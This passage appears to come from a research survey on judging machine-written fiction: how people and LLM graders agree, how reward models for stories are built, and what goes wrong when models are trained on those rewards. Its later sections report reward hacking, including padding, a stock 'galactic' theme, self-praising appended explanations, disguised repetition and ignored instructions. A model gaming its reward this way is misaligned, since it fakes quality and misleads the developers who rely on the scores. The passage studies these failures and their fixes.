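People also find long texts hard to judge. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), annotators rated ten machine-written books, averaging 49,000 words, by reading five random passages from each. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, which the study attributes to the subjectivity of the task and the length of the books. Random passages also reveal little about a book's pacing.

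In *Spoiler Alert*, agreement between annotators about possible endings fell from 0.457 on short stories to 0.272 on long ones, while the judge's agreement with people rose from 0.289 to 0.378. The two measures aren't comparable, and so don't show that the judge overtook human readers on long stories, because the study calculated the judge's agreement only on endings where the annotators agreed, which are probably the easier cases.

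Goodreads reviews are useful because their writers chose the book and usually had time to read it. They also show what readers care about when no researcher has chosen the criteria. Yang and Jin extracted more than 1,000 aspects from the reviews and grouped them under eight headings: plot, characters, writing, themes, world-building, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations. They placed pacing under plot and tone under writing.

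Goodreads users give a book only one overall rating, so Yang and Jin had to compare every score, including the one for characters, with that rating. They conclude that plot and characters influence readers most among the objective aspects, because those scores correlated best with the rating. But those scores may have correlated best because models judge plot and characters best. The comparison can't show whether a model's character scores match readers' opinions of the characters.

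The people who rate a book are also not a random sample of readers. One reviewer in the dataset gave five stars to *Reckless*, the sequel to *Powerless*, and praised its treatment of "characters I already adored". Readers who disliked the first book mostly won't buy the second, so a sequel can get a higher average than an equally good first novel. Advertising and an author's fame also influence who picks up a book and what they expect from it. So a grader that sees only the text could judge a story correctly and still disagree with its average rating.

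Reviews add a further selection bias because, on average, 31% of people who gave one star also wrote a review, compared with 17% of those who gave three stars. At those rates, a book with 300 three-star ratings and 100 one-star ratings would have 51 three-star reviews and 31 one-star reviews, so the ratio would fall from 3:1 to about 1.6:1. Yang and Jin corrected for this in NovelCritique's training data by removing reviews until the distribution of stars in the remaining reviews matched that of all the book's ratings.

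They also adjusted the training scores for strict and generous readers. If a reader's ratings have mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and the whole site's have $\mu$ and $\sigma$, then a rating $S$ becomes

$$S' = \frac{S - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}\,\sigma + \mu$$

Suppose a strict reader with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 gives a book 4 stars. If the site's mean is 3.8 and its standard deviation 0.9, the adjusted rating is 4.7. This correction removes differences in strictness but not the effect of who chose to read the book. The test used the original averages.

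Professional critics would provide a different standard, though not necessarily a better one. *A Machine Learning Approach for Evaluating Creative Artifacts* (Shrivastava, Ahmed CG and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which film audiences' ratings correlated only weakly with critics' judgements.

### Grading the critics

A review can also be polished but empty. "A haunting tour de force that lingers long after the final page" would fit thousands of novels. "The book drags until the letter turns up, and then every earlier silence makes sense" is plainer, but it makes a claim about how one book works. A good grader should prefer the second sentence if its claim is true.

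No published study appears to compare graders with people on the quality of book or film reviews. WritingPreferenceBench includes reviews in its non-fiction category but doesn't report them separately. The closest comparison concerns academic literature reviews, which summarise research on a topic. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts first, while a Qwen judge gave people an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490, a gap that means the human draft would almost never win. The judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a draft covered the important papers (a correlation of 0.55), but struggled to tell good analysis from plausible errors. The study suggests that it mistook fluency for quality. Reviewing a novel is a different task, so this result is only a reason to suspect the same problem with book reviews.

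Researchers have done more work on generating reviews of fiction than on checking those reviews with people. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* describes a training set of 263,911 stories with machine-written reviews based on the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Its pacing prompt is good because it makes the model list the scenes that stretch or compress time and argue whether each succeeds before giving a score. However, one of the three reviewer models gave a 10 in 93% of cases, and the researchers dropped it. Another model then merged the comments from the remaining two.

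A fifth model checked 700 of the merged comments and judged 97.6% specific to their story but only 72.9% faithful to its events. About a quarter of the comments were therefore specific but inaccurate. The original reviewers' comments were faithful more often, at 91.2% and 82.8%, so merging introduced many of the errors. No person verified these figures, and the checking model belongs to the same Nemotron family as the reviewer that scored 91.2%.

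Agreement between models can't replace a human check. LLM evaluators in *SAGE* (2026) agreed more than 94% of the time on interpretive questions about literature, but readers might still reject the interpretations.

Machine-written reviews also tend towards praise. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found that machine-written consumer reviews had a less varied vocabulary and a narrower range of emotions than people's, and were slightly more positive. Yang and Jin saw the same tendency towards praise in models' reviews of novels, but the models became too critical when asked for disadvantages as well.

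A grader that sees only the review can judge its style and perhaps its logic, but not whether its claims are true. It needs the book to check those, which brings back the problem of reading a long text. An experimenter could test this by changing one fact in each of several insightful reviews, such as which sister hid the letter, so that the argument reads just as well but no longer fits the novel. Readers who know the book should give the altered review a lower score, and so should a grader that has the full text.

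## Graders prompted or trained for fiction

Developers can try to fix a grader that overlooks the story with a better prompt or better training examples. Both methods have raised graders' agreement with people in published tests. But many of those tests used the same kinds of readers and texts used to build the grader, so it may have learned how one group rates stories without getting better at judging them.

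### Listing causes before scoring

In *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding* (2023), Sun, Chao and Li had a model draw a graph of a story's events and their causes before scoring it. Liu and colleagues report that this improved the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings by 3.6 to 16.6%.

Sun and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-3.5 twice. In the first prompt, they numbered the story's sentences, treated each as an event, and asked for arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a man lies down for a nap, his cat jumps on his stomach, he wakes up, he pets the cat, and they nap together. ChatGPT drew arrows from the jump to both the waking and the petting. In the second prompt, they included the arrows and asked for an overall quality score.

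The reported gain is relative, so it is smaller than it sounds. It would raise a Kendall correlation of 0.25 to between 0.26 and 0.29, and the share of story pairs in the right order from 62.5% to between 63% and 65%. Sun and colleagues also mention that just adding the word "causal" to an earlier prompt raised the correlation by 3%, close to the bottom of their range.

The graphs contained errors. ChatGPT correctly judged whether one event caused the other in 74% of the pairs that people had labelled, which was still better than the best earlier system's 70%.

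Sun and colleagues didn't train the grader on anyone's ratings, including those used to test it. The stories came from ten story-generation systems from 2021 or earlier, and the rating scale gave low marks for unrelated events and conflicting logic. A causal graph is well suited to finding these faults, because an unrelated event has no arrows connecting it to other events. The experiment therefore supports using graphs to catch incoherent plots, but not to choose between two coherent ones. Graphs for long stories such as novels would have to link scenes instead of sentences, because the number of pairs of events to check rises from 10 for five sentences to 780 for 40.

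### Rubrics, quotations and examples

A rubric's anchors, the descriptions attached to its scores, are most useful when they refer to something a reader could check. *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking* (Deering and Penn, 2025) defined a 4 for relevance as a passage that matches the planned event "except for one or two small aspects". In the Persian proverb study, Habibzadeh and colleagues defined a 5 for creativity as "highly creative and engaging", which mostly repeats the name of the criterion.

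There is little evidence that anchors help. Chhun and colleagues found that their detailed rubric lowered agreement with readers, and Chen and colleagues found that a rubric made little difference for most judges. Habibzadeh and colleagues reported good agreement with anchored criteria but did not test a version without anchors.

Some criteria are also useless for the stories being graded. Habibzadeh and colleagues attribute the low agreement on fluency in their study to the rarity of grammatical errors in modern models' writing. If nearly every story deserves the same mark, most of the variation in scores comes from small differences of opinion. A rubric for current machine-written fiction could replace fluency with something that still varies, such as whether the ending follows from earlier events.

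*Rewarding Creativity* uses one of the more ambitious rubrics, a prompt for labelling pairs of stories automatically. The model first states the scene's main dramatic purpose and writes criteria specific to it. It then applies general criteria for plot, character consistency, logic and pacing, gives specific reasons, and scores both stories out of ten. Writing new criteria for each task should help with unusual stories, but the paper doesn't compare this prompt with a simpler one.

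Asking an LLM judge to quote the story makes its reasons easier to check. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the story, and a person can decide whether it supports the judge's claim. Quotations work less well for claims about pacing, which the judge would have to support with word counts.

Worked examples have a larger measured effect. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on five collections of writing pairs. Adding five examples to the prompt raised its average accuracy from 40.9%, well below chance, to 54.3%, only slightly above it. Further examples didn't help.

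### The storytelling reward model of January 2026

*Rewarding Creativity* describes a generative reward model for story continuations. The model gets character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part, then compares two continuations and explains its choice.

According to the main text, professional screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs of stories without recording their reasons. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair in both orders, and kept the analysis only if Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriters both times. This left about 1,400 pairs. They then trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5 to imitate these analyses.

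In the second stage, the model wrote several analyses of each pair and received +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Training reinforced the reasoning that earned above-average rewards. The researchers multiplied the penalty for confident mistakes by 1.5 and halved the reward for confident correct answers, so that easy pairs had less influence. This stage used the remaining human-labelled pairs and new pairs on which several commercial models gave the same verdict in both presentation orders.

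| Grader | Agreement with screenwriters on 500 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Generative, 32B, both stages | 68.3% |
| Generative, 7B, both stages | 64.5% |
| Generative, 32B, imitation only | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judge | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 60.0% |
| Scalar, 32B | 54.1% |

The second stage added 4.9 to 6.3 points, depending on model size. This fits the suspicion that copying GPT-4.1's explanations held back the reasoning model on LitBench. But the second stage also added training data, so the gain may not all come from rewarding correct verdicts.

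The 14-point lead over the scalar model is harder to trust. *Rewarding Creativity* says in an appendix that the preference data for both kinds of model came from machine annotations, which conflicts with the main text's account of the screenwriters. If the scalar model was trained only on machine labels, it learned to match the judgments of models like Gemini, which agreed with the screenwriters just 60% of the time. The scalar model's 54.1% is within the margin of error of guessing. A scalar model can do much better with suitable data. The one that Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained on Reddit votes did so on stories from the same forum.

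The test pairs deliberately differ in dialogue, pacing and plot coherence, which makes them more relevant to narrative substance than most. But the researchers report only overall accuracy, so the model could have gained accuracy on dialogue and still be poor at judging pacing. Screenwriters labelled the test pairs too, and the researchers did not test with other kinds of readers. They acknowledge that the model reflects its annotators' preferences and may miss other aesthetic perspectives.

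### Learning from editors

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used 1,282 preference pairs from an earlier collection in which professional writers had edited machine-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, some fiction and some non-fiction. In each pair, the edited version was preferred to the original, and each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10.

They used 1,000 of the pairs for training and turned each into four examples. In two, the model saw both paragraphs, once in each order, and had to pick the better one. In the other two, it saw each paragraph alone and had to predict its score. Their best grader, WQRM (writing-quality reward model), was a small model trained on both tasks.

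The big advantage of edited pairs over upvotes is that both versions answer the same prompt and say much the same thing, so neither can win just because it has a better premise. This similarity is also their main weakness for fiction. If an editor replaces a cliché in a scene about a stolen letter, both versions still include the theft, so the pair doesn't show whether the theft belongs in the story.

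WQRM averaged 74.3% over five test sets. The table compares it with Pangram, a commercial program that only estimates whether a text is machine-written, and with OpenAI's o3 as an untrained judge.

| Test set | Pairs | WQRM | Pangram | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against machine writing (Synthetic Mirror) | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Longer stories (Art or Artifice) | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
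| Edited machine drafts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Human against human writing (Style Mimic) | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers with crowd votes (LM Arena) | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Mean | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

A program that does not assess quality can therefore average 65% on this benchmark, slightly more than o3. Without the first test set, which Pangram gets entirely right, WQRM's average falls to 67.9%, still clearly better than chance. Its result on human-written pairs shows that it does more than detect machine prose. o3 did just as well on those pairs without special training, but it may have recognised some of the originals, because the pairs compare passages by award-winning authors with imitations by graduate students of creative writing.

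WQRM beat o3 by 31 points on the edited drafts, the test most like its training data, but did no better than chance on crowd votes. This fits a grader that has learned one profession's standards, although many of the chatbot answers weren't fiction and the votes are noisy.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked nine professional writers, recruited through American master's programmes in creative writing, to rank new texts. A trained editing model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 machine-written drafts, and the researchers discarded any revision that WQRM scored below its draft. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the original, a random revision and the revision with the highest WQRM score, without knowing which was which.

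The revision that WQRM scored highest received an average rank of 1.58 from the writers, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original draft. The random revision separates the benefit of editing from the benefit of choosing well, and most of the improvement came from the choice. WQRM's top-scoring revision also had the best average rank in all three kinds of text (literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing).

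The writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time. A developer could therefore rely on WQRM when scores differ widely and have a person judge pairs with close scores.

These writers were new to WQRM, but they had much the same training as the people whose edits it learned from. Xia and colleagues tested it on a different kind of text, sets of four stories that included both machine-written and human work. WQRM picked the preferred story 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 31.1% where fluency was the deciding dimension and 16.6% where coherence was. The coherence result, based on 265 sets, is significantly worse than guessing.

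Training on edited paragraphs should produce roughly this result, but the test wasn't neutral. Other language models helped choose the preferred stories, and those models may rate highly some writing habits that WQRM had learned to penalize.

### Whole stories as training data

Xia and colleagues built a larger training set, of about 100,000 pairs of whole stories, for their own reward model, StoryReward:

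- About 6,000 pairs came from people's stories online, with the more widely read story preferred.
- About 30,000 set a human story against a machine rewrite with a deliberate flaw, such as a changed ending.
- About 10,000 compared two machine-written continuations, one by a model that had seen the human author's continuation. That one counted as better.
- In the remaining pairs, more than half of the total, a language model chose between two machine-written stories.

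The flawed rewrites come closest to teaching narrative substance, because a worse ending can damage the plot while leaving the prose readable. But the better story in these pairs is always the human one, so the model can also lower its loss by recognising machine prose. Xia and colleagues met this problem in early experiments, where directly contrasting human and machine stories gave poor results. They used the guided continuations to avoid it, since a machine wrote both versions. They checked the assumptions behind the rewrites and the continuations on only 20 samples each.

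The version of StoryReward built on Qwen3-8B picked the preferred story in 75.0% of sets, compared with 53.5% for the same model before training and 66.3% for GPT-4o. It scored 71.6% on characterization, up from 47.0% before training. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data scored 61.4%, so the base model mattered too.

Language models helped label both the training data and the test, which may have raised these scores. Some human stories in both also came from the same Reddit forum. The test of choosing among 16 drafts is better evidence than the 75.0% figure. It avoids most of these problems because the premises were new and people ranked the stories. In head-to-head comparisons, StoryReward chose a worse story than a rival reward model did less than 30% of the time.

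### Why Deering and Penn found no advantage

Liu and colleagues cite Deering and Penn for the finding that fine-tuning on human story ratings gave no advantage, but Deering and Penn's paper contains two results that support different conclusions.

Deering and Penn trained Llama 2 7B on HANNA's ratings and tested it on held-out HANNA stories. Its Kendall correlations with readers' ratings averaged 0.30 across the six criteria, compared with 0.21 for Beluga-13B with the prompt they used for comparison. The improvement was largest for engagement, from 0.11 to 0.33. So fine-tuning helped the model predict ratings of similar stories. But if the held-out stories were a random sample, most came from systems whose stories were also in the training set, and the model could have learned each system's usual quality.

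The trained scorer's linear correlation with human ratings was 0.23 on a different dataset, OpenMEVA. An older metric designed for stories had reached 0.41 and 0.33 on that dataset's two halves.

The finding of no advantage comes from a separate experiment in which the scorers helped write stories. Llama 2 generated alternative passages for each point of an outline, and a search kept the highest-scoring sequences. Deering and Penn compared the fine-tuned scorer with a prompted 1-to-5 scorer and one that used the probability of a "yes" answer to yes-or-no questions. Sixty-four people each read three stories from the same outline, one per method. Their ratings of coherence, relevance and empathy didn't differ significantly between methods.

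The readers also ranked the stories by how likely they were to buy them. The prompted scorer's stories came first, with a Bradley–Terry score of 0.88, and the fine-tuned scorer's came last, with −0.13. If these scores use the usual scale, readers would choose the prompted scorer's story over the fine-tuned scorer's about 73% of the time. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning made the stories worse, because there were only 16 outlines and Deering and Penn give no margin of error for the ranking.

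The most plausible explanation is a mismatch that Deering and Penn point out. HANNA's ratings apply to whole stories, but they used the trained scorer on single passages. A passage that sets up a later scene may get a low score from a scorer trained on complete stories. WQRM, by contrast, was trained on paragraphs and used to select them.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If a grader's scores have a linear correlation $r$ with the quality of $N$ independent drafts, and quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, choosing the draft with the highest score improves quality on average by

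$$\text{gain} = r \, m_N \, s$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values, 0.85 for three drafts and 1.87 for twenty. Kendall correlations of 0.30 and 0.21 correspond to $r$ of about 0.45 and 0.32. With three drafts, the better grader's advantage is only $0.13 \times 0.85$, or 0.11 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,300 independent ratings per method, and Deering and Penn had 64. Their search was more complicated than a single choice among three drafts, but the calculation shows why a useful grader could produce no visible improvement.

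The study also included no stories generated without a scorer, so it can't show whether scoring passages helped at all. The result is a good reason to test a grader on the task it will perform, but it doesn't contradict the gains from training on better-matched data.

### Written criteria and learned taste

A grader following a rubric rewards the qualities the rubric lists. Under Deering and Penn's relevance scale, a passage scores 5 only if it matches the planned event exactly. If the outline says that a king issues a decree, and the writer has him lose his nerve and leave it unsigned, the passage loses marks even though this may be the best moment in the story. A rubric that asks for character change would similarly penalise a tragedy about a man who refuses every chance to change.

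Adding criteria to a rubric fixes only the omissions that somebody notices. A quality such as comic timing is also hard to describe in words a grader could apply, even if most readers recognise it. At least a novelist can read the rubric and object to what it leaves out.

A grader trained on preferences can learn to recognize qualities that nobody has named. *CoKe* (2025) combines this with explicit reasons: a small fine-tuned model writes keywords and a short explanation before each rating. On StoryER, a dataset of rated stories, its correlation with human annotators was twice GPT-4's. Graders trained on preferences also learn tastes and prejudices that nobody chose to teach, and these are harder to find in a model's weights than in a rubric.

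Training labels can strongly shape a grader, as they did with WQRM. Chakrabarty and colleagues noticed that the model hadn't learned to reward excellent human writing, because its training data contained only machine drafts and their edited versions. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, all scored 7.5. The retrained model then gave a median score of 8.9 to 50 passages by award-winning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 to writing by language models given short prompts.

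Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalises, since most of the 50 authors were new to it. But the labels for the added paragraphs came from the writers' status, not from individual judgements. A weak paragraph by a prizewinner still counted as perfect, so the model could have learned to recognise prestigious prose. Having readers score the paragraphs without knowing who wrote them would have avoided this problem.

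Another option is to let users choose whose taste a grader follows. Yang and Jin describe work on personalised evaluation, in which researchers fine-tuned an open model to judge new stories as a particular reviewer would, given a few examples of that reviewer's preferences. This suits the criteria on which readers disagree most. To show that such a grader has learned more than the habits of its training group, researchers would need to exclude some reviewers, a whole genre and several writers from training, then test the grader separately on each excluded set.

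## What models learn when a grader's score is the reward

If a developer trains a model on a grader's scores, a mistake the grader makes in choosing between two stories can affect every story the model writes afterwards. Several research groups have trained models this way and recorded what happened to the writing.

### The training loop

Most of these groups use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes several stories for the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each story's score $r_i$ to get the story's advantage. For a group of $G$ stories,

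$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make stories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted policy then generates the next group of stories.

Suppose four stories score 12.0, 11.6, 11.4 and 11.0. Subtracting the mean of 11.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. Because the grader gives one number for the whole story, the algorithm has no information about which passages raised the first story's score. It makes the whole text more likely, including any padding.

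Only score differences within a group affect the advantages. If the grader overrates all four stories by 3 points, the advantages stay the same. A bias affects training when only some stories in the group have the feature the grader favours.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify trivial preferences. In the example, the top story's advantage becomes 1.39. If the scores had been 11.52, 11.50, 11.50 and 11.48, the top story would have been only 0.02 above the mean, but its advantage would have been 1.41.

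### How a small preference takes over

Imagine that 1% of a policy's stories have some feature that the grader slightly overrates, and that each update multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. After $t$ updates,

$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{0.05t}$$

The feature appears in 11% of stories after 50 updates, 60% after 100 and 99.6% after 200. Real training is less regular, but the effect compounds in the same way because each update starts from a policy that already uses the feature more often.

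An accuracy test can easily miss such a preference. If 1% of the test stories have the feature, only about 2% of pairs contain one story with it and one without. A grader that got all of those pairs wrong would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. Using the grader to choose the best of several drafts is less risky than training on its scores, because its preference is applied only once and the model that writes the drafts doesn't change.

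### Two hundred steps on LitBench's reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, from October 2026, reports on an experiment in which researchers at the company Sword Health and several partner institutions trained an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using scores from LitBench's 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. They trained it for 200 steps on LitBench's prompts, with 32 prompts per step and 16 stories per prompt, or about 102,000 stories in total.

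The researchers also tested the policy on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark. The policy writes 96 stories for it, and an LLM judge scores each one on 22 criteria, nine of which describe faults. The benchmark converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100. In a second training run, the researchers added penalties for bad habits to the same reward.

| Training reward | EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | EQ-Bench, average for steps 150–200 | EQ-Bench, step 200 | Reward model's score, average for steps 150–200 |
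|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In the first run, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end, the two policies' average rewards differed by 1.26. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 78% chance that readers prefer the story from the first policy, but EQ-Bench ranked the second policy higher.

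The drop from 58.9 to 54.8 probably overstates the decline a little, because the best checkpoint's score is the highest of several noisy ones. The averages of 56.0 and 60.8 are a safer comparison. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores and reports only one run of each kind, so a repeat could produce different scores and habits.

The clearest sign of trouble is a repeated word, which can be counted without a judge. The researchers gave the policy 971 LitBench test prompts that it hadn't trained on. By the end of the first run, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Any one of these stories might be enjoyable, but someone who asked for several on different subjects would soon notice the repetition. The reward model scores one story at a time, so repeating the word across stories didn't lower the policy's reward.

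The paper doesn't explain why this theme won. Long passages of world-building counted against a story in LitBench, so Reddit's voters are not an obvious cause. One test would be to replace "galactic" with an ordinary word and rescore the stories. If the scores stayed high, the reward model would be responding to something else in the stories, such as their enormous stakes.

The policy also named the forum r/WritingPrompts more often in its reasoning traces, the notes it writes before a story. The share of traces that did so rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% by the end. The reward model never saw these notes, but they influence the story, so the algorithm reinforces whatever notes preceded a high-scoring story. Naming the forum may have helped the policy write for that forum's voters, or it may have been a harmless habit that spread along with useful ones.

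### Penalties written during training

The second run used Dynalize, a method that finds and penalizes faults in the stories during training. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories with their rewards and looks for faults in those that scored above average. It can add at most one penalty each time, and only for a fault found in stories from at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks each new story for every fault on the penalty list. The system drops a penalty once none of the stories it samples at a step has that fault.

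The reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties the story triggers})$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the story that scored 12.0 in the earlier example triggers two penalties. Its reward drops to 11.0 and the group's mean to 11.25, so its advantage changes from +0.5 to −0.25. The other three stories now have advantages of +0.35, +0.15 and −0.25. The algorithm discourages the story it would otherwise have encouraged most.

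If all four stories had the same fault, each would lose half a point, the mean would fall by the same amount, and the advantages wouldn't change. A penalty therefore works only while some stories in a group lack the fault. In a group of 16, one story without it is enough: that story's advantage rises by 0.47, and each of the others loses 0.03. Once a habit has reached almost every story, as "galactic" did, many groups may have no story without it. This is a good reason to look for new habits every few steps instead of waiting until the end of training.

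### The habits GLM found

GLM added penalties for 15 kinds of fault in the stories. Excessive length was among the first and had three separate penalties. Some of the other faults were more specific to fiction.

| Step | Habit | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other |
| 40 | Cosmic stakes | A sheep turns out to be preventing the destruction of a continent |
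| 50 | Sentimental epilogue | Paragraphs of reflection repeat the theme after the story has ended |
| 90 | Refrain | A line from the prompt recurs word for word |
| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or sceptic gives in after a short speech, often in tears |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | Someone arrives to explain that the hero's guilty act secretly saved lives |
| 180 | Chain of revelations | Each explanation prompts a question that leads to another explanation |

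Few of these are surface features like grammar or vocabulary. The villain who changes sides after one speech has a change of character, but no events that account for it. The story of hidden heroism has a twist that settles a moral problem, and the epilogue explains what the story meant. The reward model seems to have learned that good stories contain changes of heart, twists and meaning, but not how to detect whether earlier events prepare for them. A policy can still exploit this mistake, although it is more sophisticated than rewarding long words.

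The list is GLM's interpretation of small samples, though, and nobody removed the faults one at a time to see whether the reward fell. GLM's instructions also listed inflated length and formulaic endings as typical faults, so it isn't surprising that GLM found them. Two other penalties covered garbled text and characters whose names changed partway through. These may be side effects of training that the reward model did not penalize, rather than faults it rewarded.

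The paper charts how often each story habit occurred but gives exact rates only for its other task, in which the policy replied to patients in counselling. Without penalties, over 90% of replies had at least one of that task's 20 faults, and the average reply had more than four. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" also rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the average reply had fewer than two faults.

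The researchers also tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply was free of the known faults. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model still improved and then declined on the outside benchmark, and most of its faults were different from the earlier ones. Nobody has tried the same repair on a story grader, but the result is a reason not to assume that a list of known faults is complete.

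### What the EQ-Bench scores can show

GLM 5.2 was also the EQ-Bench judge, so the comparison between the two runs is unfair. GLM wrote the penalties used to train one policy and then scored the stories by both. Some of the penalised policy's advantage could come from learning what GLM scores highly.

This overlap can't explain the decline in the first run, which used no penalties. But the decline shows only that GLM scored the later stories lower than some earlier ones. No human readers compared them. For the counselling task, the researchers had two other LLM judges score the same conversations, and both sets of scores showed the same decline and the same policy ending higher. They didn't repeat this check for the stories. Doing so would take little work, but a blind comparison by human readers of stories from the best checkpoint and from step 200 would be better evidence.

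An outside benchmark can also miss a decline completely. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using a scalar reward model and found that the trained model's responses sometimes turned into gibberish. WritingBench, a benchmark with a language model as its critic, gave the trained model 8.87 out of 10, the highest score in the study and above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. A separate grader, which Jia and colleagues say agrees closely with people, gave it 2.83, compared with 3.84 for a model trained with a different reward.

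A falling benchmark score is therefore stronger evidence of a real change in quality than a rising one. Writing that exploits one grader's weaknesses may also exploit another's, which can inflate the second grader's score and mask a decline in quality. The true decline in the LitBench experiment could be larger than four points, especially since EQ-Bench's judge also scores stories one at a time.

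### A less accurate grader that trained a better model

The alternative reward in *Writing-Zero* came from a generative reward model that compares two responses. For each prompt, the algorithm picks one of the policy's responses at random as a reference. The reward model writes criteria and a critique, then scores each response against the reference. A response that beats the reference gets +1, and any other gets −1.

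| Policy | Mean length of response | Mean length of appended explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the scalar reward | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained on pairwise comparisons | 1,292 | 58 |

In the explanation, which follows the writing itself, the model justifies or praises its work. The first policy's responses are 580 units longer (the paper doesn't specify the unit), and the explanation accounts for 359 of those. A program could remove these passages before grading, but the rest of the response would still be about 18% longer.

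On a test set of Chinese essays, workplace copy and literary writing, the scalar reward model picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the generative model. Pairwise accuracy therefore did not predict which of the two graders would train the better policy.

One possible reason is that the pairwise scheme limits the reward for an exploit. A response gets the same +1 whether the grader scores it far above the reference or just barely above it. However, the runs differed in both algorithm and grader, so this comparison can't show which mattered. Using the scalar model's scores to decide the same pairwise contests would help separate the two.

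### Repetition in disguise

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of several thousand words or more. They averaged three rewards, one for suitable length, one from a reward model for writing quality, and one that checked the format and penalised repetition. They left out a common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version.

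The policy found ways around all three. It repeated passages in slightly different words, which helped it reach the required length without triggering the repetition check. It also used stock openings such as "Early morning", which reliably earned good scores. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to text containing certain sophisticated-sounding terms, so the policy inserted them where the meaning didn't need them.

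The last of these is the clearest case in these studies of a grader rewarding vocabulary. Wu and colleagues give no rates for any of the three habits, so the problem could affect anywhere from a few stories to nearly all of them. They say stronger checks reduced the most common exploits but didn't eliminate them.

The finished *LongWriter-Zero* model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the paper's comparison. That is less impressive because Jia and colleagues' gibberish-prone policy scored higher on the same benchmark. *LongWriter-Zero* led or tied for the lead in all of WritingBench's six subject areas except literature and art.

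### Rewards that ignore the instructions

A policy can also raise its writing score by doing something other than what the user asked. In *RLMR*, a study at Tencent, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model using rewards only from a writing reward model. Its rewards and its scores from LLM judges of writing quality both rose. But its accuracy on a test of checkable instructions, such as word limits, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%, and its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average.

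Their solution is a penalty large enough to push every response that breaks an instruction below the group's mean. Let $n$ be the number of responses, $k$ the number that break an instruction, $r_{\max}$ the highest score among those $k$, and $\gamma$ the minimum distance below the mean. The penalty must be at least

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

In their example, three responses have a total score of 19, and the only one that breaks an instruction scored 8. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2$, or 4. That response's score drops from 8 to 4, and the new mean is 5.

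Dynalize's fixed half-point penalty is weaker, because an exploit that adds two points to the score still gains 1.5 points after one penalty. The stronger rule suits instructions that a story clearly follows or breaks, such as a maximum length or a required opening sentence. It would be riskier for a fault like pseudo-profound dialogue, where the checker may be wrong and a single false alarm would teach the policy to avoid a good story.

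### Purple prose under a rubric

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reward model with an LLM judge and a detailed rubric. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each story on six strengths, including narrative arc, character depth and voice, subtracted points for ten kinds of fault, and quoted evidence from the text. This is close to what critics of single scores have asked for. *POLARIS* trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts drawn from 1,388 published short stories.

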